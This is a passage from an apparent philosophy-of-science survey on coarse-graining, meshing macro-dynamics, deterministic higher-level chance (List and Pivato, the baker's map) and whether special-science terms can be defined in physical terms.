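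Recent mathematical work deals mostly with chains that are only nearly lumpable. An exact equation for the macrostates always exists, but, as *Non-equilibrium functional inequalities for finite Markov chains* (2026) points out, its rates vary with time and one needs the full microscopic dynamics to work them out. The paper instead replaces the exact process with a simpler one that involves only the macrostates, and bounds the error. *Edge-based mean-field approximation of dynamics on networks via approximate lumping* (2026) takes a similar approach to processes on networks. In an epidemic, for example, counting the infected people would be an exact lumping if everyone had the same contact with everyone else, but in a real population it also matters how many contacts the infected people have.

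Approximate lumping suits the special sciences better than exact lumping, since few of their laws are exact. But the error bounds depend on the microscopic transition rates, which are calculable for a model but unknown for an economy.

### Diffusion, fluids and gases

The best examples of meshing outside toy models come from physics. A drop of ink in still water spreads according to the diffusion equation, which in one dimension is

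∂ρ/∂t = D ∂²ρ/∂x²,

where ρ is the concentration of ink at position x and time t, and D is a constant that depends on the ink and the water. The present concentrations fix the later ones, and the equation does not mention the position of any molecule. The Navier–Stokes equations do the same for the flow of a fluid, and the Boltzmann equation for the numbers of molecules in a dilute gas that have each position and velocity. Butterfield counts all three as meshing macro-dynamics that the micro-dynamics induces, subject to four qualifications.

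First, meshing may last only for a limited time. In 1975 Oscar Lanford derived the Boltzmann equation from the collisions of hard spheres, but only for a fraction of the average time between a molecule's collisions. In 2024 Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma extended the derivation to any period over which the equation has a well-behaved solution.

The second qualification allows for exceptional microstates. Suppose ink has spread through a glass of water, and we reverse the velocity of every molecule. The concentrations stay the same, so the macrostate does too, but under classical mechanics the ink would gather back into a drop. The diffusion equation is wrong about this microstate. Such microstates make up a tiny part of their cell by the standard measure, so one can neglect them if that measure is a good guide to what happens in practice.

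Third, the coarse-graining may not be a simple partition, as Butterfield's example of determinism arising from randomness shows. Water molecules buffet a grain of pollen at random, so no one can predict its path. But if one averages over all the ways the buffeting could go, the probability of finding the grain in each place evolves deterministically, according to a Fokker–Planck equation. The macrostate here is a probability distribution, which a single grain does not have in the way that it has a position.

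The fourth qualification is that some deductions hold strictly only in an idealised limit, in which the number of molecules goes to infinity while quantities such as density stay fixed or change in a suitable way. A real gas has finitely many molecules, so the macro-law is only approximately true of it.

The history of these equations suggests that, even with so many allowances, the meshing requirement still rules out many equations. *Probability and Irreversibility in Modern Statistical Mechanics* (2021) points out that physicists derived several of them, including the Boltzmann equation and the Vlasov and Balescu–Lenard equations for plasmas, from the lower level before testing them. Numbers such as D can also be calculated from the lower level, and the results agree well with experiment.

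There is also a general reason why these macro-laws need no information about the past. According to *Reconstruction of Markovian dynamics from untimed data* (2015), a standard equation for macroscopic quantities becomes memoryless when the system has a clear separation between fast and slow processes and the macroscopic quantities are the slow ones. Molecules in water lose all trace of their earlier velocities in a tiny fraction of a second, while ink takes minutes to spread. By the time the ink's concentration has changed noticeably, the molecular details left out of the equation have changed many times and their effects have averaged out. This averaging doesn't happen in the low/high example, because the omitted detail, the position within the cell, changes at a steady pace and determines exactly when the system leaves.

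These results bear on why anyone should coarse-grain. According to *Understanding probability and irreversibility in the Mori-Zwanzig projection operator formalism* (2021), Robertson justifies coarse-graining by the autonomous macro-dynamics it reveals. She rejects the common justification that instruments are imprecise, because it would make irreversible processes such as mixing illusory or dependent on human observers. Her own justification avoids this problem, since whether a partition meshes does not depend on how precisely anyone can measure. The 2021 paper objects that philosophers consider coarse-graining almost entirely in connection with irreversibility and neglect its much wider use in physics.

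Gresham's law needs the same kinds of allowances, but larger ones. The region where bad money has just entered circulation must contain some microstates in which everyone happens to go on paying in gold, and the law eventually fails if the government stops fixing the exchange rate. Economics also cannot require every cell to mesh, since nobody expects a law for the leftover cell of states without an economy. It only needs most microstates in the "bad money" region to go on to the "hoarding" region. In the twelve-state example, the partition {5}, {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}, {6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11} does not mesh as a whole, but 5 is always followed by a state in the third cell. Physicists can calculate roughly how rare the exceptions are for diffusion, but for Gresham's law the only evidence is the record of past economies, from which we cannot tell what proportion of the microstates behave as the law says.

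### Macrostates chosen for their predictive power

Working scientists usually start with what they can measure, not with the dynamics, and improve their categories when predictions go wrong. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, turn this practice into a definition. They group histories of past observations into classes called causal states, where two histories belong to the same class if they give the same probabilities for all future observations. Causal states always form a Markov chain. No prediction from past observations can beat one based on the causal state, and no coarser grouping of histories predicts as well. On this view, good macrostates are those that coincide with their own causal states.

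In the twelve-state system, even and odd are already good macrostates, but low and high are not, because a system that has just become low has a different future from one that has been low for five steps. Grouping the histories of low and high observations by their futures gives twelve causal states, one for each microstate.

A ferromagnet is a less drastic case. How a piece of iron responds to a magnetic field depends on the fields applied to it earlier, so the present field is not enough to predict the response. One also needs either a record of past fields or the iron's present magnetisation, a single variable that can replace the history. Economists do something similar when they add people's expectations to a model of prices, although they may not be able to measure those expectations.

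Observations can also be too detailed. In some liquid crystals, the rod-shaped molecules look the same when turned end over end, so distinguishing the two directions would add only noise to a record. The right amount of detail also depends on the time scale. If a litre of gas at fixed temperature is observed once a year, this year's pressure and energy don't help predict next year's, so the best partition for prediction has just one cell.

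Shalizi and Moore compare levels by their efficiency, the fraction of the information in a state that helps to predict the future. They estimate that specifying the internal energy of a cubic centimetre of argon takes 33.3 bits (a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes/no question), of which 28.9 help to predict the energy a millisecond later, giving an efficiency of 0.87. Specifying the microstate takes about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and its efficiency over a nanosecond is about 0.5. They say that the thermodynamic level emerges because its variables are easier to predict in this sense. The two figures use different time steps, but Shalizi and Moore note that this favours the microstates, since the efficiency of the energy description would be close to 1 over a nanosecond.

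The scientist chooses what to observe, and the dynamics then fix the causal states. The method therefore does not pick out one correct division of phase space. Starting with parity and starting with the remainder on division by 3 give different divisions, both of them good.

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, use histories in a related test. They call a macro-process informationally closed if its own past predicts its future as well as the full microscopic past does. Their example is software, since the result of adding two numbers on a computer depends on the numbers but not on what individual electrons are doing. Low/high passes this test, because someone who has seen the last change from high to low knows exactly where the system is. Informational closure is thus weaker than meshing, which allows only the present macrostate as evidence, and passing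 the test doesn't guarantee a simpler model. The simplest model that predicts low/high needs twelve states, as many as the microscopic model, while the simplest one for parity needs two.

Closure is also too easy to achieve. Rosas and colleagues give the example of a component that is pure noise, which is informationally closed because nothing predicts its future, but has no structure to describe. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, similarly object that collapsing every microstate into one macrostate satisfies any requirement of consistency between levels. They therefore treat closure, strict or approximate, as one condition and ask separately whether the coarse description improves on the fine one in some stated respect, such as how reversible its dynamics are. They accept that the answer depends on the respect one chooses. *Emergence* (2025), a review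 covering physics, biology, sociology and computer science, adds that it is unclear how closure relates to novelty, which many people have in mind when they call something emergent. A law that parity alternates, for example, is closed but hardly novel.

### Incompatible divisions

Several divisions of the same states can each have good laws, which raises the question of how much a scientist using one division could learn about another. *Complementarity in classical dynamical systems* (beim Graben and Atmanspacher 2006) considers a scientist who observes the system's cell at every step, over an unlimited past and future. If this record identifies the microstate, apart from a negligible set of exceptions, the partition is called generating. Low/high is generating, since any six observations in a row identify the state. Even/odd is not, because the first observation makes every later one predictable,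 so the later ones add no information. In a finite system like this one, a partition that meshes can be generating only if its cells are single states, so the property that gives a coarse partition its law also prevents its record from identifying the microstate.

Beim Graben and Atmanspacher call two partitions compatible if unlimited observation with each yields the same distinctions, and incompatible otherwise. They borrow the term "complementary" from quantum mechanics for the extreme case, in which the two have no distinctions in common. Their example is a square in which nothing moves. One partition divides it into left and right halves and the other into top and bottom halves, and no amount of watching for left and right will reveal whether a point is in the top half. The even/odd and remainder-by-3 partitions are complementary in the same sense. Since generating partitions are rare,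 and mathematicians know them for very few systems, they conclude that one should generally expect descriptions based on ad hoc partitions to be incompatible. *Epistemic Entanglement due to Non-Generating Partitions of Classical Dynamical Systems* (beim Graben, Filk and Atmanspacher, 2012) repeats that compatibility holds only under very specific conditions.

"Incompatible" is a strong word for this relation, since the partition by remainder on division by 4 refines the even/odd partition, both mesh, and a state's remainder determines its parity. The definition still counts them as incompatible because only the remainder partition distinguishes 0 from 2. The comparison with quantum mechanics also has limits. Unlike a quantum particle's position and momentum, the parity and remainder of each of the twelve states are both exact, and someone who uses both descriptions can know both.

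Combining the two descriptions also preserves their laws. If two partitions mesh with the same dynamics, so does their joint refinement, because each part of the combined description determines its own successor. For example, even/odd and the remainder on division by 3 together give the remainder on division by 6, which has a law of period 6. Two complementary sciences can therefore have a joint law that researchers in either one could not discover from their own observations, however many they made.

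## Chance at the higher level in a deterministic world

When a partition does not mesh with the dynamics, the present macrostate does not determine the next one, even though the present microstate does. Scientists often assign probabilities to the possible next macrostates. Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, gives the example of crossing two pea plants that each carry one dominant and one recessive version of both the gene for pea shape and the gene for pea colour. By Mendel's laws, an offspring has a probability of 1/4 of carrying two identical versions of each gene. Geneticists use this figure without knowing whether the molecules involved move deterministically.

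If the molecules move deterministically, the 1/4 could be an objective chance, like the chance in standard quantum mechanics that a radioactive atom decays within the next hour, or it could reflect only what geneticists don't know about the molecules. The dispute is about chances strictly between 0 and 1, which philosophers call non-trivial.

### Branching histories

List and Pivato argue that higher-level chances can be objective in a deterministic world. They start from the fact that macro-histories can branch when micro-histories do not. In their example, the microstates are real numbers, and coarse-graining rounds each one to the nearest integer. Five micro-histories follow different paths from the start, and none ever splits. Up to time 9, all five round to the same integers, but afterwards they round to different ones. The macro-history up to time 9 therefore has several possible continuations,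 which makes the higher level indeterministic.

A rule that doubles the state at each step has the same effect. Starting from 0.10, the states are 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.80, which round to 0, 0, 0 and 1. Starting from 0.15, they are 0.15, 0.30, 0.60 and 1.20, which round to 0, 0, 1 and 1. After two zeros, the next macrostate can be either 0 or 1, because doubling enlarges the difference between the starting points until rounding no longer hides it.

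Branching only means that more than one continuation is possible. Whether the continuations also have chances depends on what a chance is.

### What a chance must do

Schaffer, in *Deterministic Chance?*, argues that a deterministic world contains no non-trivial chances. His method is to set out the connections that any probability must have with other concepts to count as a chance. List and Pivato accept the method and adapt his six requirements, or desiderata, to histories:

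1. Anyone who learns that an event has a chance of p should believe to degree p that it will happen, whatever else they know about the past.
2. An event has a non-zero chance at a given time only if it happens in some possible continuation of the history up to that time.
3. Only events that are still in the future have non-trivial chances.
4. If a set-up recurs with all its intrinsic properties the same, the chances are the same.
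5. The laws fix the chances.
6. A cause raises the chance of its effect, unless a backup cause was ready to produce it anyway.

The first condition is a version of David Lewis's Principal Principle. The last condition, which follows a suggestion by Glynn, replaces one of Schaffer's that several philosophers found unclear.

The Principal Principle gives the quickest argument against chance in a deterministic world. Let L state the laws, let Hₜ state the whole history up to time t, and let C be the degrees of belief of a reasonable person before any evidence comes in. Lewis's principle then implies that the chance of an event A at t is

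Chₜ(A) = C(A | L and Hₜ).

If the laws are deterministic, L and Hₜ together entail either that A happens or that it does not. The right-hand side, and therefore the chance, is 1 or 0. The second desideratum gives the same result, because a deterministic history has only one continuation at any time. So does the third, since List and Pivato count an event as future only if the past has not already settled it. According to Glynn, Schaffer saw no conflict with the third but saw one with the fifth, because he held that deterministic laws do not give non-trivial chances. Glynn replies that this is true only of the fundamental laws, since Mendel's laws give such chances and could hold in a deterministic world.

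None of this applies to a history that branches. List and Pivato describe a toy universe with one particle, which moves one place left or right at each step. If its laws give each direction a chance of 1/2, every path of n steps has a chance of 1/2ⁿ, which is consistent with all six desiderata. They then point out that one can replace micro-histories with macro-histories in each desideratum. "The past" then means the macro-past, and an event is possible if some macro-continuation includes it. Since macro-histories can branch in a deterministic world, the higher level can have non-trivial chances even though the lower level has none.

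A higher-level chance function assigns probabilities only to sets of macro-histories. The chance of heads given the position and momentum of every particle in the coin is therefore undefined at that level, because the condition is not one of the events the function covers. This is List and Pivato's reply to the objection that we could still predict what happens next from the exact microstate. They call the objection a category mistake because it mixes two levels of description. Their point is about which concepts are available at a level, so it would hold even if someone could measure the microstate.

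### A test for mere ignorance

Not every higher-level probability is a chance, however. Before a gambler throws two dice, the chance of a double one is 1/36. If the dice have landed behind a screen, you should still believe to degree 1/36 that they show a double one, but this now expresses only your ignorance of something that has already happened. List and Pivato turn the difference into a test. A probability for an event E is purely epistemic, meaning that it reflects nothing but missing information, if

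Pr(E | hₜ) = 0 or 1,

where hₜ is the complete history up to now at the level in question. The complete macro-past includes how the dice landed behind the screen, but not how they will land on the next throw.

The low/high division of the twelve-state cycle does not produce lasting chances, because an observer who has seen one change can predict all the later ones. Someone who arrives mid-cycle, sees "low" and gives a probability of 1/6 that "high" comes next is only missing information about the macro-past. If all twelve states are equally likely at the start, successive observations of "low" before the first change raise that probability from 1/6 to 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and finally 1.

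List and Pivato's account faces a difficulty if the system has a first moment. The system's macro-histories then branch during the first few steps, and the account allows the probabilities at those steps to be chances, even though these probabilities arise only from the unknown starting state. The difficulty does not arise if the system has always been running.

### The baker's map

The baker's map works differently. Its microstates are the points of a square with sides of length 1, and it moves each point as follows:

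T(x, y) = (2x, y/2) if 0 ≤ x < 1/2

T(x, y) = (2x − 1, (y + 1)/2) if 1/2 ≤ x ≤ 1.

As Werndl explains in *Evidence for the Deterministic or the Indeterministic Description?*, the map stretches the square to twice its width and half its height, cuts the result down the middle and stacks the right half on top of the left half. It can represent a particle that bounces off several mirrors and keeps returning to the square, if one ignores friction. Apart from some points on the edges, every point has exactly one future and one past. This makes it a cleaner example than the tent map, which List and Pivato use. The tent map takes s to 2s in the lower half of the interval from 0 to 1 and to 2 − 2s in the upper half, so 0.3 and 0.7 both go to 0.6, and one can't tell from 0.6 which of them came before.

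Now let an observer record only whether the point is in the left or the right half of the square. To see what the record reveals, write the coordinates in binary, as x = 0.x₁x₂x₃… and y = 0.y₁y₂y₃…, where each digit is 0 or 1. The point is on the left when x₁ is 0 and on the right when x₁ is 1. Doubling a binary number moves all its digits one place to the left, and halving it moves them one place to the right, so the map takes

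(0.x₁x₂x₃…, 0.y₁y₂y₃…) to (0.x₂x₃x₄…, 0.x₁y₁y₂…).

Each step removes the first digit of x and stores it at the front of y. The observer therefore sees x₁ now, x₂ after one step and x₃ after two. If the probability of each region equals its area, the digits are independent and each is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. From the macro-past, the observer can learn the digits now stored in y and the current first digit of x, but nothing about the later digits of x.

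For example, a point that starts at (0.824, 0.4125) moves to (0.648, 0.70625), then to (0.296, 0.853125) and then to (0.592, 0.4265625), so the observer sees right, right, left, right. The first three observations show only that x began between 0.75 and 0.875. The fourth is "left" for starting points in the lower half of that interval and "right" for those in the upper half. In general, n observations confine the starting point to a strip of width 1/2ⁿ, and the next observation cuts the strip in half. The probability of "left" is therefore 1/2 after any macro-past, however long, so it does not count as purely epistemic under the test.

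Using smaller cells would not remove the probabilities. If the square is divided into sixteen equal squares, each is followed by one of two others, with probability 1/2 each. Werndl (2009), in *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?*, proves that some probabilities remain for any division into a finite number of two or more cells, each with non-zero area. No such partition therefore meshes with the baker's map. The theorem applies to systems whose trajectories spread over the whole space and in which no region, apart from trivial ones, returns exactly to itself after a fixed number of steps. The twelve-state cycle does not meet this condition because the set of even states returns to itself after two steps, which is why parity follows an exact law.

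But probabilities for a single step are not enough to show that the past leaves the future open. Werndl's theorem also covers a point that moves round a circle by the same irrational fraction of the circumference at each step. If an observer records which half of the circle the point is in, there are 2n possible records of n observations, and only two of them have more than one continuation. After 100 observations, the macro-past determines the next observation for 198 of the 200 possible records. For the baker's map, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible records, and every one of them can continue either way.

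The map and the partition alone do not determine that "left" has a probability of 1/2. If each digit of x had a probability of 1/3 of being 0, "left" would have a probability of 1/3 after any macro-past. List and Pivato accept that many chance structures fit the same histories, and say only that equal probabilities are the most natural choice because they treat the two cells alike. But if the laws must fix the chances, something lawlike must determine the measure, such as a law about the universe's initial states.

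Gallow uses a different approach, the method of arbitrary functions. Spinning a roulette wheel slightly faster changes the colour on which it stops, so almost any smooth probability distribution over the initial speeds gives black a probability of about 1/2. The same goes for the baker's map, because a smooth distribution is almost uniform across a very narrow strip. Gallow takes the initial distribution from reasonable degrees of belief. Emery, in *Chance and Determinism*, would not count the result as fully objective, since reasonable belief depends partly on the believer's evidence and powers of reasoning.

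### Whether this is still ignorance

An incompatibilist, who denies that determinism and non-trivial chance can coexist, can accept all of this mathematics. Schaffer calls such probabilities "objectively informed" and grants that they have scientific credentials, but regards them as epistemic. Suppose a casino offers even odds on left or right. The odds are fair for anyone who sees only which half the point is in, but a customer who knows x to ten decimal places can win about thirty bets in a row. A chance is supposed to guide belief whatever else one knows about the past, and this customer would be wrong to rely on 1/2. On this view, leaving out information that exists is a form of ignorance, even if everyone in a science does it.

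List and Pivato separate the reasons for using a level from the facts at that level. Even if people describe the world in macrostates only because their minds and instruments are limited, those limits do not determine whether the macro-past leaves the next macrostate open. List and Pivato also argue that their critic can no longer distinguish dice about to be rolled from dice already rolled behind a screen, since both probabilities would be epistemic. This argument is weaker, because the critic can still say that knowing the macro-past would remove ignorance about the hidden dice, while only knowing the microstate would remove ignorance about the dice not yet rolled.

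List and Pivato also argue against the idea that one level settles whether there is chance at all the others. For any set of branching histories, one can imagine a lower level that consists of a book and a clock. The book contains one complete history, including the future, and never changes, while the clock shows the time. This lower level is deterministic, yet reading off the entry for the current time gives the branching histories again. Conversely, one can put an indeterministic level under any deterministic one by adding a random 0 or 1 to each state at each step. List and Pivato conclude that levels could alternate between determinism and indeterminism forever, with no lowest level. They do not suggest that physics is like this. But if a deterministic level anywhere below is enough to make a probability epistemic, no evidence could ever show that a chance is genuine. An incompatibilist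 may accept this consequence, because there can be chances even if nobody can prove that there are.

The best argument that higher-level chances are objective is that they explain what happens. For about 96% of the baker's square by area, a series of 100 observations contains between 40 and 60 lefts, and an observer's ignorance cannot explain why lopsided series are so rare. Emery makes this argument about gases, which almost never contract into one corner of their container. Scientists explain this by saying that such a contraction is very improbable, and a probability that explains what a gas does cannot depend on anyone's evidence. Incompatibilists can reply that the exact starting state explains each individual case. They can also accept that the sizes of regions are objective without calling them chances, and the argument from explanation does not rule this out.

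### Coarse-graining events instead of states

The philosopher David Kinney attacks the argument for emergent chance at the point where it separates the levels. List and Pivato coarse-grain the states, which gives them a new set of histories and a new collection of events. Kinney coarse-grains the events and keeps the original collection. His function φ takes each event E to an event φ(E) that contains it:

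E ⊆ φ(E).

For example, φ might map "the point starts at x = 0.824" to "the point starts in the right half". Both are sets of micro-histories, so one probability function can assign probabilities to both. The probability that the point is in the left half at the next step, given the exact microstate, then makes sense and is either 0 or 1. Kinney also proves that every way of coarse-graining states has a function φ whose coarse events match the higher-level events one to one, so his method can express everything theirs can.

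He argues that it also makes better sense of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend reverses when one divides the data more finely. Suppose 90% of mild cases recover with a drug and 80% without it, while 30% of severe cases recover with it and 20% without it. If doctors give the drug to 10 mild and 90 severe patients, and withhold it from 90 mild and 10 severe ones, 36% of the treated patients recover, compared with 74% of the untreated patients. A patient deciding whether to take the drug needs to compare the coarse figures with the finer ones, which would be difficult if one could not use both in the same calculation.

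Kinney's construction makes the charge of a category mistake hard to defend. List and Pivato themselves note that their higher-level events have the same structure as part of the lower-level collection, so one can always translate between the two. They could still reply that Kinney has shown only that one can take the microstate into account, and that only the desiderata at a level determine whether a probability is a chance at that level. This reply would bring them closer to Glynn and others, who keep a single collection of events and restrict the information that counts as admissible in the Principal Principle. Handfield and Wilson (2014) generalise the restriction, so that each choice of admissible evidence gives its own chance function.

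Such a restriction is harder to defend when the excluded information is not microscopic. If we instead divide the baker's square into top and bottom halves, the record of which half the point is in also behaves like a series of fair coin tosses, and past observations never determine the next one. But the map sends every point on the left to the bottom half and every point on the right to the top half, so knowing the point's side is enough to predict the next observation. The left/right division is no finer than the top/bottom division. One science can therefore assign a chance of 1/2 to an event that an equally coarse science predicts with certainty.

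List and Pivato could say that someone who knows both facts is using a third level, the joint refinement of the other two, which has its own chances. They would then have to say which level's chances should guide someone who has information from several levels. The natural answer is the finest level available, but for someone who knows the microstate, every chance at that level is 0 or 1.

The dispute is thus about whether "the past" in the desiderata can mean the macro-past alone. Eagle (2019), in *Chance, Determinism, and Unsettledness*, finds a similar deadlock over the word "possible". Both sides agree that an event with a non-zero chance must be possible. Schaffer takes "possible" to mean compatible with the laws and the physical facts in full detail, while his opponents take it to mean compatible with the laws and the facts as described at some level. Since people use the word in both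 ways, the shared principle cannot settle the dispute.

Eagle therefore proposes a principle without that word: if an event has a non-zero chance, it cannot already be settled that it will not happen. An outcome can be settled before it is known, as when a committee has voted but not announced the result. Eagle thinks that defenders of deterministic chance can resist the argument from this principle, but perhaps only by making a less plausible claim than before. In the baker's map, the tenth digit of x is there from the start, so it is hard to see what could remain unsettled about the tenth observation. List and Pivato would have to say that the observation is settled at one level and unsettled at another, which sounds odder than saying that it is possible at one level and impossible at another.

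## Whether special-science terms can be defined in physical terms

A science can divide phase space into regions that support laws or chances even if nobody can describe those regions in the language of physics, but reducing the science to physics requires such descriptions. Most later accounts of reduction revise or attack the one the philosopher Ernest Nagel gave in 1961. Nagel modelled reduction on what logicians call a definitional extension, in which the higher-level laws follow logically from the basic theory once it has a definition for each higher-level term.

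The definition of a predicate P has the form

for every x: P(x) if and only if φ(x),

where φ contains only predicates of the basic theory and logical words such as "and", "or", "not" and "some". It has to be true of the right things, but it need not capture what anyone means by P. As Butterfield points out, φ can also describe a role instead of a material. For example, something is locked if it has some physical property or other that keeps it shut until someone applies the right key or code. Nagel also wanted φ to play a part in the basic theory, which would exclude a definition of money that merely joined many unlike objects with "or".

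### Temperature in an ideal gas

Nagel's main example was the reduction of thermodynamics to statistical mechanics. The ideal gas law is PV = NkT, where P is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules, T the temperature and k a constant. Newton's laws contain no term for temperature, so the gas law cannot follow from them without a definition of temperature in mechanical terms.

Suppose the gas is in a cubic box with sides of length L, and a molecule of mass m moves towards one wall at speed vₓ. It bounces back, crosses the box and returns after a time 2L/vₓ, and at each bounce it gives the wall a momentum of 2mvₓ. The average force on the wall is therefore mvₓ²/L. Adding up the forces from all N molecules and dividing by the wall's area gives P = Nm⟨vₓ²⟩/V, where the angle brackets mean an average over the molecules. If the molecules move equally in all three directions, ⟨vₓ²⟩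 is a third of ⟨v²⟩, and so

PV = (2/3)N⟨½mv²⟩.

For an ideal gas of N molecules, mechanics alone shows that PV equals (2/3)N times the mean kinetic energy of the molecules. The bridge principle is that this mean kinetic energy equals (3/2)kT, and substituting it gives PV = NkT. At 300 kelvin (27 °C), the mean kinetic energy is about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which for nitrogen corresponds to a typical speed of about 517 metres per second. The cell for temperature T in phase space contains infinitely many microstates, but one short formula describes them all, because they are the microstates in which the squares of the 3N momentum components add up to 3NmkT.

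In a sense, we chose the definition so that the law would hold, but the same definition also has to work in other laws. If all the energy of a gas is the kinetic energy of molecules moving from place to place, warming one mole by one degree at constant volume should take about 12.5 joules. Measurements on helium and argon agree with this.

The definition also needs restrictions, because it holds only for a gas that is in equilibrium and at rest as a whole. A jet of nitrogen molecules that all fly in the same direction at 517 metres per second has the same mean kinetic energy as nitrogen gas at 300 kelvin, but its temperature isn't 300 kelvin. A complete reduction would therefore have to define equilibrium in mechanical terms too.

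### When the derived law corrects the original

The derivation treated molecules as points. If each molecule keeps the others out of a small volume b, the result is approximately P(V − Nb) = NkT. For nitrogen at room temperature, this raises the calculated pressure by about 0.2% at atmospheric pressure and by nearly 20% at a hundred times the density. Attraction between the molecules lowers it. Strictly speaking, a realistic mechanical theory therefore contradicts the ideal gas law. It also contradicts the second law of thermodynamics, which does not allow for the rare microstates from which mixed ink gathers back into a drop.

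Nagel counted such cases as reductions if the original law closely approximates what follows from the basic theory, and Butterfield reports that Nagel called them "approximative". The philosopher Kenneth Schaffner included the correction in the model itself. On his account, as Votsis and Schurz explain, one derives a corrected version of the old theory, which must be strongly analogous to the original.

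Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010), in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, defend a model of this kind. One first derives a result from the basic theory and assumptions about the particular system, such as the size of the molecules. One then uses bridge principles to put this result in higher-level terms, and finally shows that it is strongly analogous to the original law. The assumptions must not entail the law by themselves, or the basic theory would contribute nothing. The three authors conclude that the usual objections to Nagel either disappear on closer inspection or raise real philosophical questions without refuting the model. Their follow-up, *Confirmation and reduction* (2011), uses probability theory to argue that evidence for either theory supports the other once the reduction is in place.

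*Ernest Nagel's Model of Reduction and Theory Change* defends the original model instead. Nagel's conditions apply to two theories as they stand at a given time. So as physicists revised thermodynamics and mechanics in the late nineteenth century, they produced a series of reductions, some more successful than others. On this view, these revisions are part of the history of science and don't need to be included in the definition of reduction.

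Neither version includes a general measure of how close is close enough. A critic could say that with a loose enough standard, anything reduces to anything. The gas case suggests a partial answer, because the basic theory also predicts where the old law fails and by how much, which a vague resemblance would not do. Franklin (2026) would not regard the lack of a formal standard as a defect. In *Against Rigour*, he argues that the pursuit of rigour has distracted philosophers of physics from the questions that led them to study reduction.

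Butterfield thinks that reduction, at least approximate reduction, is widespread within physics and even between physics and other sciences. He cites the quantum explanation of chemical bonding as one of the successes. There is no comparable derivation for economics, which raises the question of whether the necessary definitions exist.

### Regions without descriptions

If economic facts supervene on physical facts, then "a monetary exchange is taking place" corresponds to a definite set of microstates, those that the map σ sends to economic states in which the sentence is true. To define the sentence in physical terms, we also need a finite sentence of physics that is true in exactly those microstates. List calls a higher-level sentence reducible when such a physical sentence exists.

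Fodor was willing to grant that, at least in the actual world, some physical predicate is true of all monetary exchanges and nothing else. He imagined "an immortal econophysicist" who finds it. People have made only finitely many exchanges so far, so a list of times and places would do. But a law also has to cover exchanges that could have happened and did not, and Fodor doubted that the predicate would still fit those. These possible exchanges correspond to infinitely many points of phase space, which no finite list can name one by one.

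List argues that most regions of an infinite phase space have no finite description. Every sentence is a finite string of symbols, so we can arrange all the sentences of physics in a numbered list φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. We can then pick a different microstate xₙ for each sentence φₙ and define R as the region that contains xₙ exactly when φₙ is false in xₙ. No sentence describes R, because each φₙ is wrong about whether xₙ is in R. The regions that do have a description can be put in a numbered list, but an infinite phase space has uncountably many regions, which is too many for any such list, so almost all of them have no description.

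List concludes that supervenience does not entail explanatory reducibility, the possibility of translating every higher-level explanation into lower-level terms. He accepts that the regions of physical state space that a particular science picks out might all have physical descriptions, but thinks this would be a "cosmic coincidence".

The problem with this conclusion is that the sentences of economics are also finite strings, so we can number them too. There are enough physical sentences for every economic sentence to have its own translation, so we cannot tell by counting alone whether "money" has a physical definition. By the same argument, almost all real numbers have no finite description, yet π, √2 and every other number that a textbook singles out have one. If scientists picked regions at random, it would be a coincidence for all the regions of a science to have descriptions. But people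 learn what money is from a limited number of examples, using senses and instruments that respond to physical differences. This does not prove that money has a physical definition, but it means we should not be astonished if it has one.

However, definability can fail even when the higher-level language has only one term. Dewar, Fletcher and Hudetz (2019), in *Extending List's Levels*, give an example that we can picture as an endless row of lamps. The lower-level language has one basic sentence for each lamp ("lamp 1 is on", "lamp 2 is on" and so on), and these can be combined with "and", "or" and "not". The higher-level language has one basic sentence, F, which is true when all the lamps are on and false otherwise. F therefore supervenes on the lamps. Suppose that some lower-level sentence is true exactly when F is. Because the sentence is finite, it leaves out at least one lamp. If all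 the lamps are on and we switch that one off, the sentence stays true but F becomes false. So no lower-level sentence defines F.

This example depends on the lower-level language being weak. If we add the word "every" to that language, we can define F in four words, as "every lamp is on". Whether a term has a physical definition therefore depends on what we allow the language of physics to contain, and physicists already use much more than "and", "or" and "not", including integrals and limits.

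An approximate reduction also doesn't need exact definitions. By a standard theorem of measure theory, a finite number of boxes whose corners have fractions as coordinates can match any region of phase space with a finite, well-defined volume, and the mismatched volume can be made as small as we like. Every such region therefore has finite descriptions as close as we want, even though most of the regions have no exact description. But these descriptions may be extremely long. For a litre of air, cutting each axis of phase space just once produces 2 to the power of 1.5 × 10²³ boxes.

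### Infinite definitions and very long ones

Some philosophers treat supervenience as reduction with infinitely long definitions. *Global Supervenience Without Reducibility* (Leuenberger 2018) discusses a proof by Kim that constructs such definitions for properties that depend only on the basic properties of the thing that has them. He joins all the basic properties of each possible realiser with "and", then joins the resulting clauses with "or". David Lewis held that if supervenience succeeds, the only remaining question is whether there is a definition "less than infinitely complex".

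Whether something is money depends on its surroundings, so Kim's proof does not apply directly. In such cases the only plausible kind of supervenience is global, which compares whole worlds instead of single objects. Leuenberger argues that global supervenience does not guarantee a definition even if sentences can be infinitely long. If there is no upper limit on how many objects a possible world can contain, the clauses a definition needs may be too numerous to form a set, and an infinite sentence can only join the members of a set. This problem does not arise for the phase space of a single system, because its points form a set.

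Butterfield thinks that whether a definition is finite matters less than whether people can understand it. A definition that runs to a million pages is as useless to a scientist as an infinite one. He also notes that failing to find a definition is poor evidence that any definition would have to be infinite. For example, nobody can define a "well-composed" picture in terms of the colours at each place on the canvas, but we should expect that even if the definition were finite, provided it was too long to understand.

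A version of List's count applies to definitions. The hundred numbered balls in the Ehrenfests' two urns have about 1.27 × 10³⁰ microstates, so every set of microstates has a finite definition, which is a list of its members. A million pages of 3,000 characters each, using 100 symbols, allow fewer than 2 to the power of 2.1 × 10¹⁰ different texts. There are 2 to the power of 1.27 × 10³⁰ sets of microstates, so almost none of them has a definition of a million pages or less. But "there are 70 balls in the left urn" briefly defines a set of about 2.9 × 10²⁵ microstates, and that set is one of the cells that has a law. As before, the count covers all possible groupings, and the groupings that interest scientists may be unusual.

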